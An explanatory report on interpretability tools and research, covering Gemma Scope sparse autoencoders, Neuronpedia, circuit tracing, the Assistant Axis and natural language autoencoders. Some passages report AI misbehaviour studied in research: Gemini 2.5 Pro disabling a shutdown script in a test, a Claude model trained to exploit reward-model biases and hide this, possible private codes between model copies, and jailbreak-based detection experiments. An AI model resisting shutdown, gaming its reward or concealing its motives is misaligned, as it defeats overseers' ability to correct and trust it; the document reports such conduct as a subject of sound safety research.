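Outsiders can still train small SAEs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes SAEs trained on about 50 million tokens for one layer of the smallest Gemma 2 model. The activations for those tokens would take up less than half a terabyte. The paper still uses Gemma Scope for comparison. A university group could hardly reproduce Gemma Scope's coverage, which includes SAEs of several sizes at every layer of several models.

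### Research that used the suites

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to study why models make things up. They found features that fire when the model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film, and others that fire when it does not. Steering with these features could make the model invent facts about an unknown name or decline to answer an easy question. The SAEs were trained on the base model, yet the features also affected refusals in the chat version, which suggests that chat training reused a mechanism the base model already had.

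Researchers who already suspected that models distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones could train a probe on examples of both, without using SAEs. But according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay from Google DeepMind, the researchers found these features by chance while investigating hallucination. They got the idea from the SAEs, which is a better argument for SAEs than the steering result. The study is not a clean example of outside research, however, because its two lead authors had tested Gemma Scope before its release and two members of the team that built it were co-authors.

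Google DeepMind lists hallucination among the areas of safety research that the first suite enabled, and this study supports the claim. The list also includes finding secrets that a model knows, but the team's own essay says the best method for this was a prefill attack, which forces the first words of the model's answer and requires no SAE. A third item, training safer models, probably refers to a project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang. They removed the directions for unwanted concepts from a model's activations during fine-tuning, so that the model would not learn from a misleading cue present in every training example.

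Two later studies with no such obvious connection to the team depended on the suites' coverage and would have been far more expensive without ready-made SAEs. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether automatically written feature labels still apply when a text changes language, script or wording. The researchers analysed every layer of the largest Gemma 3 model and repeated the core analyses on two smaller ones. They chose public SAEs and labels because they wanted to audit the tools that people use. For *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), researchers compared the features active on a short prompt with those still active when it became part of a composed prompt, and steered all five sizes of Gemma 3.

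Other studies used an SAE only as a supplement. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) used one small SAE on one layer of a Gemma 3 chat model to pick out the features that best matched each class of sentence, and presented the result as exploratory, without statistical tests. Other parts of the analysis used the activations directly. Still, the free SAE let a single researcher try the idea at almost no expense.

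Download counts would not distinguish these uses, and the Google DeepMind landing page for the second suite doesn't track downloads anyway. It is more informative that many of the studies are about SAEs themselves. *AxBench*, the steering comparison in which SAE features performed much worse than prompting, also used Gemma Scope. The release made it much easier to find SAEs' weaknesses, and Google DeepMind's own team soon began studying them too.

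### The harmful-intent experiment

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how well SAEs worked for detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests hidden in jailbreaks. They had expected SAEs to have an advantage on this task. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The team reasoned that a probe restricted to a few SAE features would have to rely on the important concepts, and so would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

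The training set had 4,046 prompts from two collections, one of harmful requests and one of harmless ones. The researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. They also turned some into innocent requests, for instance by asking only how many words the harmful text contained. To test how well the probes generalised, they used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training set.

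They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training set, 1.0 on similar prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. An SAE probe with about 20 features fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected it to outperform. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

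The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which let the probe use all the features at once. On similar prompts it scored only 0.002 below a probe on the original activations, but on unfamiliar prompts it scored 0.048 below. Part of the problem was therefore that the SAE had lost information, which a better choice of features could not have recovered. The team also considered that "harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly with a handful of features.

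SAEs did help find flaws in the data. One of the features that best separated the two sets responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental clues before the final comparison. Smith and colleagues admit that this slightly biased the comparison against SAEs, since the linear probe also benefited from the cleaning.

One commenter on the post objected that the comparison was unfair. A linear probe learns from labelled examples of exactly the concept the researchers want, while an SAE learns without labels and might find the model's own, slightly different notion of harm. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse. The objection is a reasonable defence of using SAEs to study a model's thinking, but a weaker defence of using them to catch harmful requests, because there the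 people running the system decide what counts as harmful.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks, also in the comments, argued that SAEs are most useful where the right labels don't exist. Marks's example was a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and has learned to rely on gender. If every female example in the data is a nurse and every male one a professor, no set of labels can separate gender from profession. Researchers can still look through the SAE's features for those about gender and switch them off. Marks conceded that deleting certain words also worked well in that case, so the task had been easier than expected.

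Smith and colleagues decided to give lower priority to fundamental research on understanding and improving SAEs. They said their own probing result would not have been enough to justify this, but many other groups had reported similar failures at probing, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge, and there were few convincing successes. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour, but speculated that the field had put too much effort into them.

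### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

One of those failures came from a much broader test. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or the emotion in a tweet. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with and without Gemma Scope's SAEs, and repeated the core tests on a Llama model. Two of Gemma Scope's makers were co-authors of this paper too, so they had good reason to hope for a better result.

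The researchers tested a procedure that tries several kinds of probe on each task, picks the one that scores best on a validation set, and applies it to new data. They first ran it with five standard methods, then added SAE probes as an option. The SAE probe scored best on the validation set in 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on new data fell slightly. Presumably the SAE probe scored best by luck on some of those tasks and replaced a method that would have done better on new data.

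An SAE can improve a probe only slightly when clean data is plentiful, so Kantamneni and colleagues also tested harder conditions. They cut the training examples to as few as two, made one class much rarer than the other, and mislabelled up to half the examples. SAE probes did not improve average performance in any of these conditions. When the researchers changed the test data, for example by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters, a standard probe generalised better than the SAE probe.

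The features' labels suggested a possible cause. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the test included other languages. The SAE probe used eight features, including a relevant one for mentions of living rooms and a seemingly irrelevant one for objects related to scientific experiments. When the researchers had a language model rank the features by relevance and kept only the best one, the test score rose by 0.024. Readable features thus helped the researchers improve the SAE probe, though a standard probe had not needed this fix.

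The paper also weakens the case for using SAEs to clean data. Kantamneni and colleagues could find the same kinds of flaws by looking at the texts that a standard probe scored highest. An earlier version of the work had been more favourable, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* the researchers call the new results "substantially more negative". They also warn that accurate reconstruction, which most SAE research had tried to improve, may be a poor measure of usefulness.

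All these tasks came with labels, so the study doesn't address Marks's argument. But it makes SAEs hard to recommend to anyone who has a labelled dataset, even a small or messy one.

### The case for pragmatic interpretability

By December 2025 the team had drawn general lessons about research from its experience with SAEs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes that researchers stop treating the reverse-engineering of whole models as their main goal. It recommends that they pick a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, find a task on today's models that measures progress towards solving it, and try the simplest methods first.

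The essay uses SAEs as a cautionary example. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. It later could not say what a smaller but still substantial reconstruction error meant for anyone trying to use an SAE. It learned far more from experiments like the one on harmful intent. It concluded that SAEs are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to build a dataset.

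An investigation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates the preference for simple methods. In a test, the model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to look at its activations.

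Critics of the essay worry that this approach rewards quick results. One commented that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and asked readers to imagine Darwin having to explain in advance how a theory of evolution would be useful. The team accepts that some of the field should do curiosity-driven research, and says its members disagree about how much. But it expects too many people to choose such research anyway, because researchers enjoy it.

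### Why the team released a larger suite anyway

Nine months after lowering the priority of SAE research, and less than three weeks after the essay, the team released SAEs and related tools with over a trillion parameters in total. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* briefly explains that the team had deprioritised fundamental research on such tools but still hoped they would be useful to the community. In the technical paper, Google DeepMind adds that it was encouraged by the quality of the research done with the first suite, and that more people were using SAEs to study how models carry out complex tasks.

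The team had stopped trying to improve SAEs but still thought them worth having for exploration, which helps explain the release. The main objection to using an SAE for exploration is the cost of training it, and a public release removes that cost for everyone else. The paper's list of suggested research fits this reading. The 2024 list had a heading for improving SAEs. The new list omits that heading, adds debugging and searches for hidden goals, and includes tests of SAEs against simple baselines.

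The March results also shaped the new suite. Smith and colleagues had tried several ways to make a chat SAE and found that they all worked about equally well. They recommended further training a base-model SAE on some conversations as the default, and they also tested a penalty on features that fire too often. Gemma Scope 2 used both ideas, so the team may simply have had much of the work ready. The paper is dated September 2025, three months before the release.

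The release is still in tension with the claim that the field had over-invested in SAEs, because free tools for every layer of a popular family of models will probably draw more people into SAE research, including some who would have done better with a probe. The forum announcement links to the team's reasons for scaling back, but Google DeepMind left them out of the official blog post, where it presented the suite as a way to accelerate practical safety work on jailbreaks and hallucinations.

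## Neuronpedia, a free platform for exploring model internals

Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope as weight files. Anyone can look up its features on Neuronpedia. The small nonprofit Decode Research develops and runs the site, which also hosts work from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and several academic groups.

### From guessing game to research platform

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built the first version of Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using data that OpenAI had published. It grew into a role-playing game with pixel art, a leaderboard and an item shop. Players read texts that made a neuron fire and guessed what the texts had in common. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

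However, the players' success is harder to judge because the scores came from a language model. The model read an explanation and predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each word of a text, and the score measured how closely the predictions matched the neuron's actual activity. In a discussion on Manifund, a website for charitable grants, Lin explained that the test used the texts on which the neuron was known to fire most strongly. This choice of texts favours explanations that are too broad.

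Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 on the word "cat", but only after a colour. The explanation "the word 'cat'" correctly predicts every activation on "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", so the correlation is 1. Adding "my cat", "the cat" and "a cat", where the neuron doesn't fire, to the test would lower the correlation to 0.58. But a list of the neuron's strongest examples wouldn't include those phrases.

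In early 2024, Lin dropped the game because it served only one narrow research question. Lin and Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, then turned the site into a service for people who study sparse autoencoders (SAEs), starting with about 295,000 features that Bloom had found in GPT-2 Small. They added a public programming interface in March. The launch post, *Announcing Neuronpedia*, compares the plan to the shared databases of genes and proteins that biologists use. It also says that if SAEs turn out to be no good, the site should help researchers find that out quickly. The site has helped a little with this by supplying the feature labels for the AxBench study, in which SAE features steered models poorly.

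On 31 March 2025, Lin made the code open source and published the site's public data, after pausing most new functions for two months to tidy up. Anyone can now run a private copy with their own model and SAEs. In November 2026 the site returned to its original subject, neurons, and added 8.6 million of them from nine models, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

### One feature's page

Feature 130263 at layer 11 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has a page on Neuronpedia with the label "lens". It belongs to an SAE with 131,072 features that the researcher Andy Arditi trained.

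Making such pages involves running the model and the SAE over a large sample of text and recording where each feature fires most strongly. The project's instructions, reproduced by the software index ecosyste.ms, describe an example run on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, from a public text collection called the Pile. The run takes between half an hour and a few hours. The "lens" feature is active on 0.004% of tokens, so a run of that size would find about 126 examples of it. It would find only about three examples of a feature that fires once in a million tokens, which leaves little evidence for judging what the feature represents.

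The page also lists the output tokens that the feature makes more likely. The usual way to find them is to multiply the feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its last activations into a score for each possible next token:

$$\text{effect on token scores} = W_U\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here the top entries are " lens" (0.12), " Lens" (0.11) and " lenses" (0.10). " lush" and ".ArrayList" are further down, at 0.07, and look like noise. The calculation leaves out what later layers do with the feature, so it is only a rough guide.

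Next, a language model writes the label. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash produced "lens" with a method that shows the model the tokens that activate the feature most strongly, each with 24 tokens of surrounding text, and asks for a short answer. A user later requested a second label from OpenAI's o4-mini, using an older method that OpenAI devised for neurons. The second label describes a broader feature, in a full sentence about camera equipment that mentions "aperture" and "focal" as well as "lens". A visitor can check it by typing a sentence about apertures and seeing whether the feature fires. Lin and Bloom added this test because the strongest examples can be misleading.

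Neuronpedia can also score labels with Delphi, an open-source program from the research group EleutherAI. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the paper behind Delphi, introduces five scoring techniques, since people cannot check millions of labels by hand. In one, a language model reads the label and has to pick out the passages that activate the feature from a set that also includes passages that don't. Unlike the test in the game, this can show that a label like "the word 'cat'" is too broad.

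Visitors can find the feature by searching for "camera", which returns features whose labels have a similar meaning. This works only if the label is good. They can also enter a sentence about cameras and see which features respond most when the site runs it through the model, a method that doesn't depend on labels.

To steer a model, a visitor chooses a feature and a strength, then compares the model's answers with and without steering. In an example from *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025), a small Gemma model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Turning up a feature for California changed the answer to Sacramento.

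Every feature has its own web address, which researchers can cite, embed in an article or collect in a list. The site's suggested citation credits only Lin and Neuronpedia, so a paper about the "lens" feature would need to cite Arditi's SAE separately.

### What can go wrong with a label

Some labels are wrong because they are based on the wrong token. The older method labelled one feature in Gemma 2 2B "citation numbers", even when the label was written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a capable model. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, points out that the token straight after the feature's peak was always "8". The feature was predicting the next token, but the label described the current one. Lin's new method also gives the labelling model a list of the tokens that come next and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most, which changed the label to "say 8". Lin warns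 that the new method may miss subtle patterns in longer texts, though no example had turned up at the time.

The choice of labelling model matters too. On the page for Neuronpedia's new method, *np_max-act-logits*, one Gemma feature has the label "con" from Gemini 2.0 Flash and "science/tech" from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, though both models used the same method. The example text is about a study population that was "non-consecutively included", so the first label apparently reflects the letters and the second the subject. Another label, from OpenAI's o3, includes some of the model's working and reads "3 – TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS mostly photography terms → photo captions".

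A label can also be accurate but too general to be useful. Existing methods gave labels like "snippets of code" to parts of an OpenAI model that had learned only from Python code, so the description fit almost everything. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a labeller written for Python, which produced the more specific label "for loop and its iterable".

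Neurons are harder to label than SAE features because many respond to several unrelated concepts. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that single-pass labeling methods struggle with such neurons. Its method groups a neuron's activations by meaning, then refines an explanation for each group by checking it against the neuron. This problem became more important for Neuronpedia once it added 8.6 million neurons.

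In November 2025, Neuronpedia relabelled many Gemma Scope features with a newer method, but only at selected layers, according to its *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. In the 2-billion-parameter model, these were layers 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24. Neighbouring layers may therefore have labels from different methods, and a researcher who compares layers by their labels could mistake the effect of a new labelling method for a difference in the model. It is unclear how much of AxBench's criticism of labels still holds, because the study came out ten months before the update.

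*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes many of the labelling settings as "vibes-based", including the wording of the prompt and the choice of data to show the model. Labelling with a leading model can be expensive, and scoring costs even more. As a cheaper alternative, Lin and Chanin tried feeding the directions of SAE features to a new Anthropic tool that translates activations into text. Some of the results matched the existing labels, but Lin and Chanin did not know why the method worked, or why it worked only sometimes.

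### How much the site holds and how much people use it

Neuronpedia has grown quickly, as figures from its own posts and homepage show.

| Date | What the site held or added |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | About 295,000 features from one model |
| March 2025 | 11 models, over 60 million features, over 50 million labels, over 4 terabytes of data |
| January 2026 | Pages for over 64 million more features, from Gemma Scope 2 |
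| October 2026 | 40 models, counting different sizes and chat versions separately, and over 5 terabytes |
| November 2026 | 8.6 million neurons added |

The total is probably well over 120 million features, although the October 2026 homepage still advertises a search over 50 million.

Usage figures are much scarcer. In June 2025, Lin reported a record 100,000 calls to the programming interface in one day. Visitors had also generated almost 5,000 attribution graphs in the two weeks since that feature launched.

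A hundred thousand calls could come from very few people. Fetching every feature of Arditi's SAE one at a time takes 131,072 calls, so a single script could break the record in a day. Lin and Chanin later asked users not to collect features this way and pointed them to the bulk downloads, which suggests that some people were doing it. Even if every call on the record day had been for a different feature, covering all 60 million at that rate would take 600 days, so most of the features have probably never been viewed by a person.

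People have built on the site, which is more telling. Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences, wrote a program that loads Neuronpedia's attribution graphs and searches them for recurring patterns, a technique from systems biology. Giuseppe Birardi used the site's measures of graph quality to test a way of simplifying graphs automatically. By April 2026, 98 people or groups had copied the code on GitHub, though many such copies go unused.

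### Who pays and who supplies the content

Austin Chen of Manifund gave Neuronpedia an early grant of $2,500 after Lin had built a working version, and estimated that the work would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 at market rates. By 9 February 2024 the grants had run out and Lin was paying the bills personally. Lin was then working more than 70 hours a week and doing all of the programming, design and support. Lin asked for $250,000 to cover a year, of which about $90,000 would go on taxes, $36,000 to $60,000 on servers and databases, and much of the rest on living costs. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund linked to the effective altruism movement, eventually paid for the year.

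By October 2026, Neuronpedia listed Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters but did not give amounts. Lin has also thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund. One donor, Jaan Tallinn, funded all of its 2024 grants, about $19 million, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Small donations seem to contribute almost nothing, since the public fundraising page, *Decode*, names only one donor, David Chanin, who develops software for Decode.

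Neuronpedia has few funders, and most of them give because they worry about the risks of AI, so a change in that community's priorities could lead several to withdraw at once. One of them, the Long-Term Future Fund, is already closing, and its successor is starting with about $1 million for its entire field, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

The laboratories benefit greatly from the site. Anthropic, for example, can publish a method and leave much of the work on a public interface to Decode. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) directs readers to Neuronpedia to explore the results. When Anthropic launched another tool in July 2026, Neuronpedia extended it to ten more models within the week. Of the nine releases the site featured on its homepage in October 2026, five came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme and two from Google DeepMind.

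Charitable money may have paid for some of the Neuronpedia pages that showcase Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards* requests money for the computing needed to make and label 40 million of these pages, and states that none of Decode's other funding was for this task. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, had suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it. If Decode completed the plan, Google DeepMind's release accounted for as much as two-thirds of the features on the site in March 2025.

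Chen found the same request short on detail. Lin replied that the vagueness was deliberate, in case Google DeepMind did not want some of the specifics made public, but then added more detail because the project was public anyway.

None of this shows that a laboratory has kept anything off the site. Neuronpedia hosts AxBench's data alongside the Google SAEs that did badly in it, and it accepts SAEs from individuals and academic groups, including a team at Fudan University. Laboratories are more likely to influence how Decode spends its time, even without asking, because a small team can give priority to its most prominent partners. In June 2025, Lin apologised to volunteers for being slow to review their code and said the team had been busy preparing a release with Anthropic.

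Neuronpedia's code and data are open, so other people could put its pages back online if Decode closed. The live functions would be harder to replace, because steering and testing need a separate running server for each model, and the larger models need expensive hardware. Decode already limits the use of some of these functions. Its interface for Anthropic's activation translator allows each user 120 requests an hour, with up to 16 tokens per request, although researchers can ask for more at no charge.

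### SAELens and interp-engine

Decode also maintains SAELens, a free software library led by Chanin for training and using SAEs. It gives SAEs from different groups a common format, so researchers can switch between them without rewriting much of their code. To add a new SAE to Neuronpedia, a researcher uploads the weights to a public site, adds an entry to SAELens's list, generates the pages with a companion program, and contacts Lin to publish them.

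SAELens includes SynthSAEBench, a test for comparing SAE designs. It uses artificial activations that contain about 16,000 known features, so researchers can check whether an SAE has found the right ones. They can't check this directly on a real model, because its true features aren't known. However, an SAE that does well on artificial data may still do badly on a real model.

Speed is a more basic obstacle to using these tools outside research. Researchers often run models with Transformers, a library that is easy to modify but slow when many people use a model at once. Companies prefer specialised programs such as vLLM, which is much faster but gives less access to a model's activations. On 31 August 2026, Decode released interp-engine, which builds on vLLM and lets users read or change activations at 34 kinds of location in a model. According to Lin, standard vLLM supports only the residual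 stream.

In *Introducing: interp-engine* (2026), Lin reports that interp-engine has over 40 times the throughput of Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large Chinese open model. Throughput is the total amount of text processed in a given time, so a batch of experiments that took 40 hours might now take one. A single user may see a smaller gain. In a demonstration with one of Anthropic's tools on the same model, interp-engine finished about seven times faster than Transformers and gave the same output. Decode also compared interp-engine's results on more than 50 models with those of other programs, and found several errors in the other programs.

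Lin describes the speed as "near-production", but the headline figures all compare it with that of Transformers. A comparison with vLLM itself would be more useful to a company that already uses vLLM, because it would show how much speed the company would lose by reading activations.

Other groups have worked on the same problem. *vLLM-Lens*, an add-on from a UK government software repository, was 8 to 44 times faster than existing alternatives on a single graphics processor, according to its developers. They expected a planned version of a rival library to close the gap. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how Goodfire modified a fast serving program to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, in one overnight run. The tests used different models and baselines, so they don't show which program is fastest.

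The only production user Lin names in the announcement is Neuronpedia, where the extra speed has allowed Decode to host larger models and relax some of its limits. But people use Neuronpedia to inspect models, and Lin mentions no company that uses interp-engine to monitor or steer a chatbot for its customers. Some companies may not need interp-engine for that, because a simple probe can often work from the residual stream alone, which standard vLLM already exposes.

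## Anthropic's open tools for tracing and translating model computations

Researchers had nothing to run once the Golden Gate Claude demonstration closed. But starting in May 2025, Anthropic and members of its fellowship programme released five tools with public code. All five run on other companies' open-weight models, and Neuronpedia hosts a version of each.

### How circuit tracer builds an attribution graph

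In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers tracing computations from feature to feature inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) introduced them as a follow-up to the research behind Golden Gate Claude. There was no public code for the method until 29 May, when Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a library for drawing attribution graphs.

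Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) demonstrate *circuit-tracer* on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Google's Gemma 2 2B correctly continues with "Austin". The model might have memorised the link between the two cities, or it might first have worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

The software runs the model on the prompt and uses transcoders to describe the work of each MLP block as a small number of active features. It then freezes the attention patterns, which set how much each token takes from each earlier one, and the factors that rescale the activations. With these held fixed, the total input to a feature $t$ is a simple sum over the features and input tokens that came before it:

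$$z_t = b_t + \sum_s a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of source $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how strongly that source affects $t$ on this prompt. The product $a_s\,w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the arrow from $s$ to $t$. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives input from a "Texas" feature with $a_s = 4$ and $w_{s \to t} = 0.5$, and from a "capital" feature with $a_s = 3$ and $w_{s \to t} = 0.4$. The arrows then have weights of 2 and 1.2. If the total input is 3.5 and $b_t$ is zero, the remaining 0.3 comes from an error node, which represents whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce.

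The software repeats this for the active features and for the most likely next tokens, stopping at ten tokens or once they cover 95% of the probability. The complete graph is too dense to read, so the user chooses how much of the total influence to keep and the software removes the weakest nodes and arrows. The user then labels the remaining features and groups those that seem to have the same function. In the Dallas graph, Hanna and colleagues found a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin".

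To check this reading, they made a second graph for Oakland and found features for California. They went back to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the Texas features by −4, and set the California features to ten times their original strength.

| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | below 0.036 | 0.303 |

The model's top answer was California's capital, so the later layers were apparently still looking up a capital, and only the state they received had changed. Such a large push towards California could instead have made the model talk about the state in general, much as Claude talked about the Golden Gate Bridge. In another test, the researchers reversed a group of Spanish features while Gemma was completing a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan, and the model continued in English.

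Both tests reproduced behaviour that Anthropic had already found in its own models, so they show that the tool works but give little evidence of how often it will uncover something new. Hanna and colleagues also describe several limits. Each graph explains one prompt, and nobody yet knows how to combine many graphs into a general account of a task. Labelling and grouping are mostly manual. If much of the influence comes from error nodes, the graph may miss an important mechanism. And because the attention patterns are frozen, the Dallas graph can show that information about Texas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to "Dallas".

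The library made the method much easier to try. It handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in earlier open-source work, and the smallest Gemma 2 model runs on Google's free notebook service. Since January 2026 it has accepted any model in the Transformers library, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). However, someone still has to train transcoders for every layer. Google DeepMind had already trained the ones used for Neuronpedia's first graphs, as part of Gemma Scope.

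Researchers at Goodfire and EleutherAI soon put graphs of small models on Neuronpedia. In August 2025, several organisations published a joint survey of circuit analysis, which Neuronpedia announced with the line "Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!" Meta researchers later trained their own transcoders and helped make the library compatible with them.

### Adding attention to the picture

OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University in China, responded most directly to the attention problem. Its graphs add nodes for features of the attention blocks. Selecting one of these nodes shows the pairs of features, one at each of two positions in the text, that made the model attend from one position to the other. Lin and colleagues added these graphs to Neuronpedia in April 2026 for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. In the Dallas example, a user can now investigate what made the model attend back to the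 city.

HeadVis, Anthropic's own tool for studying attention, lets researchers browse attention heads one at a time and does not build graphs. An attention block consists of several heads, each of which draws on earlier tokens in its own pattern. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compare the tool to the pages researchers already use to examine features.

Neuronpedia had pages for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models by June 2026. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) used the site to find an induction head, which helps a model repeat a sequence it has seen before. They sorted their model's 192 heads (8 in each of 24 layers) by a precomputed induction score and opened one near the top. On a text that repeats the name of a beetle, "Glenea anticepunctata", the head attends from each part of the name to whatever followed that part last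 time. Induction heads are already well known, so the example mainly shows how quickly a newcomer can now find one.

Anthropic's *headvis*, the code page for HeadVis, describes the tool as a reference implementation that is "not maintained and not accepting contributions". By contrast, outside contributors have continued to add functions to circuit-tracer.

### The Assistant Axis

A chat model normally answers as a helpful assistant, but a long or manipulative conversation may pull it towards another character. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis*, from January 2026, presents a way to detect and limit this drift. The work came out of the company's fellowship programme and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

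The researchers recorded the activations of several open-weight models and mapped a "persona space" for their characters. One direction in this space, the Assistant Axis, was associated with assistant-like behaviour and lay close to helpful, professional human types. Projecting the model's activations onto this axis therefore tracks how far it has drifted from that behaviour.

The researchers then limited the drift with activation capping. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the axis, with length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed, the edit amounts to

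$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \max(0,\ \tau - \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}$$

With $\tau = 2$, an activation that scores 5 on the axis stays as it is, while one that scores −1 moves up by 3. Capping should damage ordinary answers less than the clamping in Golden Gate Claude does, because it leaves most of them unchanged.

On Neuronpedia, visitors can compare a capped version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with the normal one, using prepared conversations or their own. Chanin and colleagues say that the capped model is better at avoiding harmful and flattering replies but is "not unbreakable", and invite people to attack it. Such a side-by-side demonstration is good for finding failures, but it cannot measure how often capping works.

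An outside project, Asude Demir's *Persona Explorer*, supports the basic finding. For this five-week course project, Demir described each character by its sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and looked for the direction along which the characters differed most. Assistant-like roles fell at one end and theatrical ones, such as a pirate, at the other.

### How a natural language autoencoder turns activations into text

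Attribution graphs take some skill to read, but natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic released in May 2026, produce a few short paragraphs of English about a single activation. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the method as an Anthropic fellow. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that Slava Chalnev, a researcher outside the company, independently came up with nearly the same idea.

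*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first, the verbalizer, receives a prompt asking it to describe an activation, with the activation inserted where one of the words would go. The second, the reconstructor, must reconstruct the activation from that description alone. It contains only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

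Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the training scores each description by how well the reconstructor does with it. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ the average activation, the score over many texts is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}$$

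The reconstructor would score 0 if it always guessed the average and 1 if it were perfect. It learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. The verbalizer produces several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that led to better reconstructions more likely.

Without further training, the copies produce nonsense because a language model has never been given one of its own middle-layer activations in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

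The two copies could in principle develop a private code, because the score does not require the text to mean what it appears to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling the points within them. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

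The researchers also tested whether the descriptions correspond to something the model uses. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had started the next one. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered Claude with the difference between the two outputs. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, though some of the new lines were clumsy.

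### The auditing game

The main practical test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained it on made-up documents about 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An AI auditor had to find the cause of the model's odd behavior.

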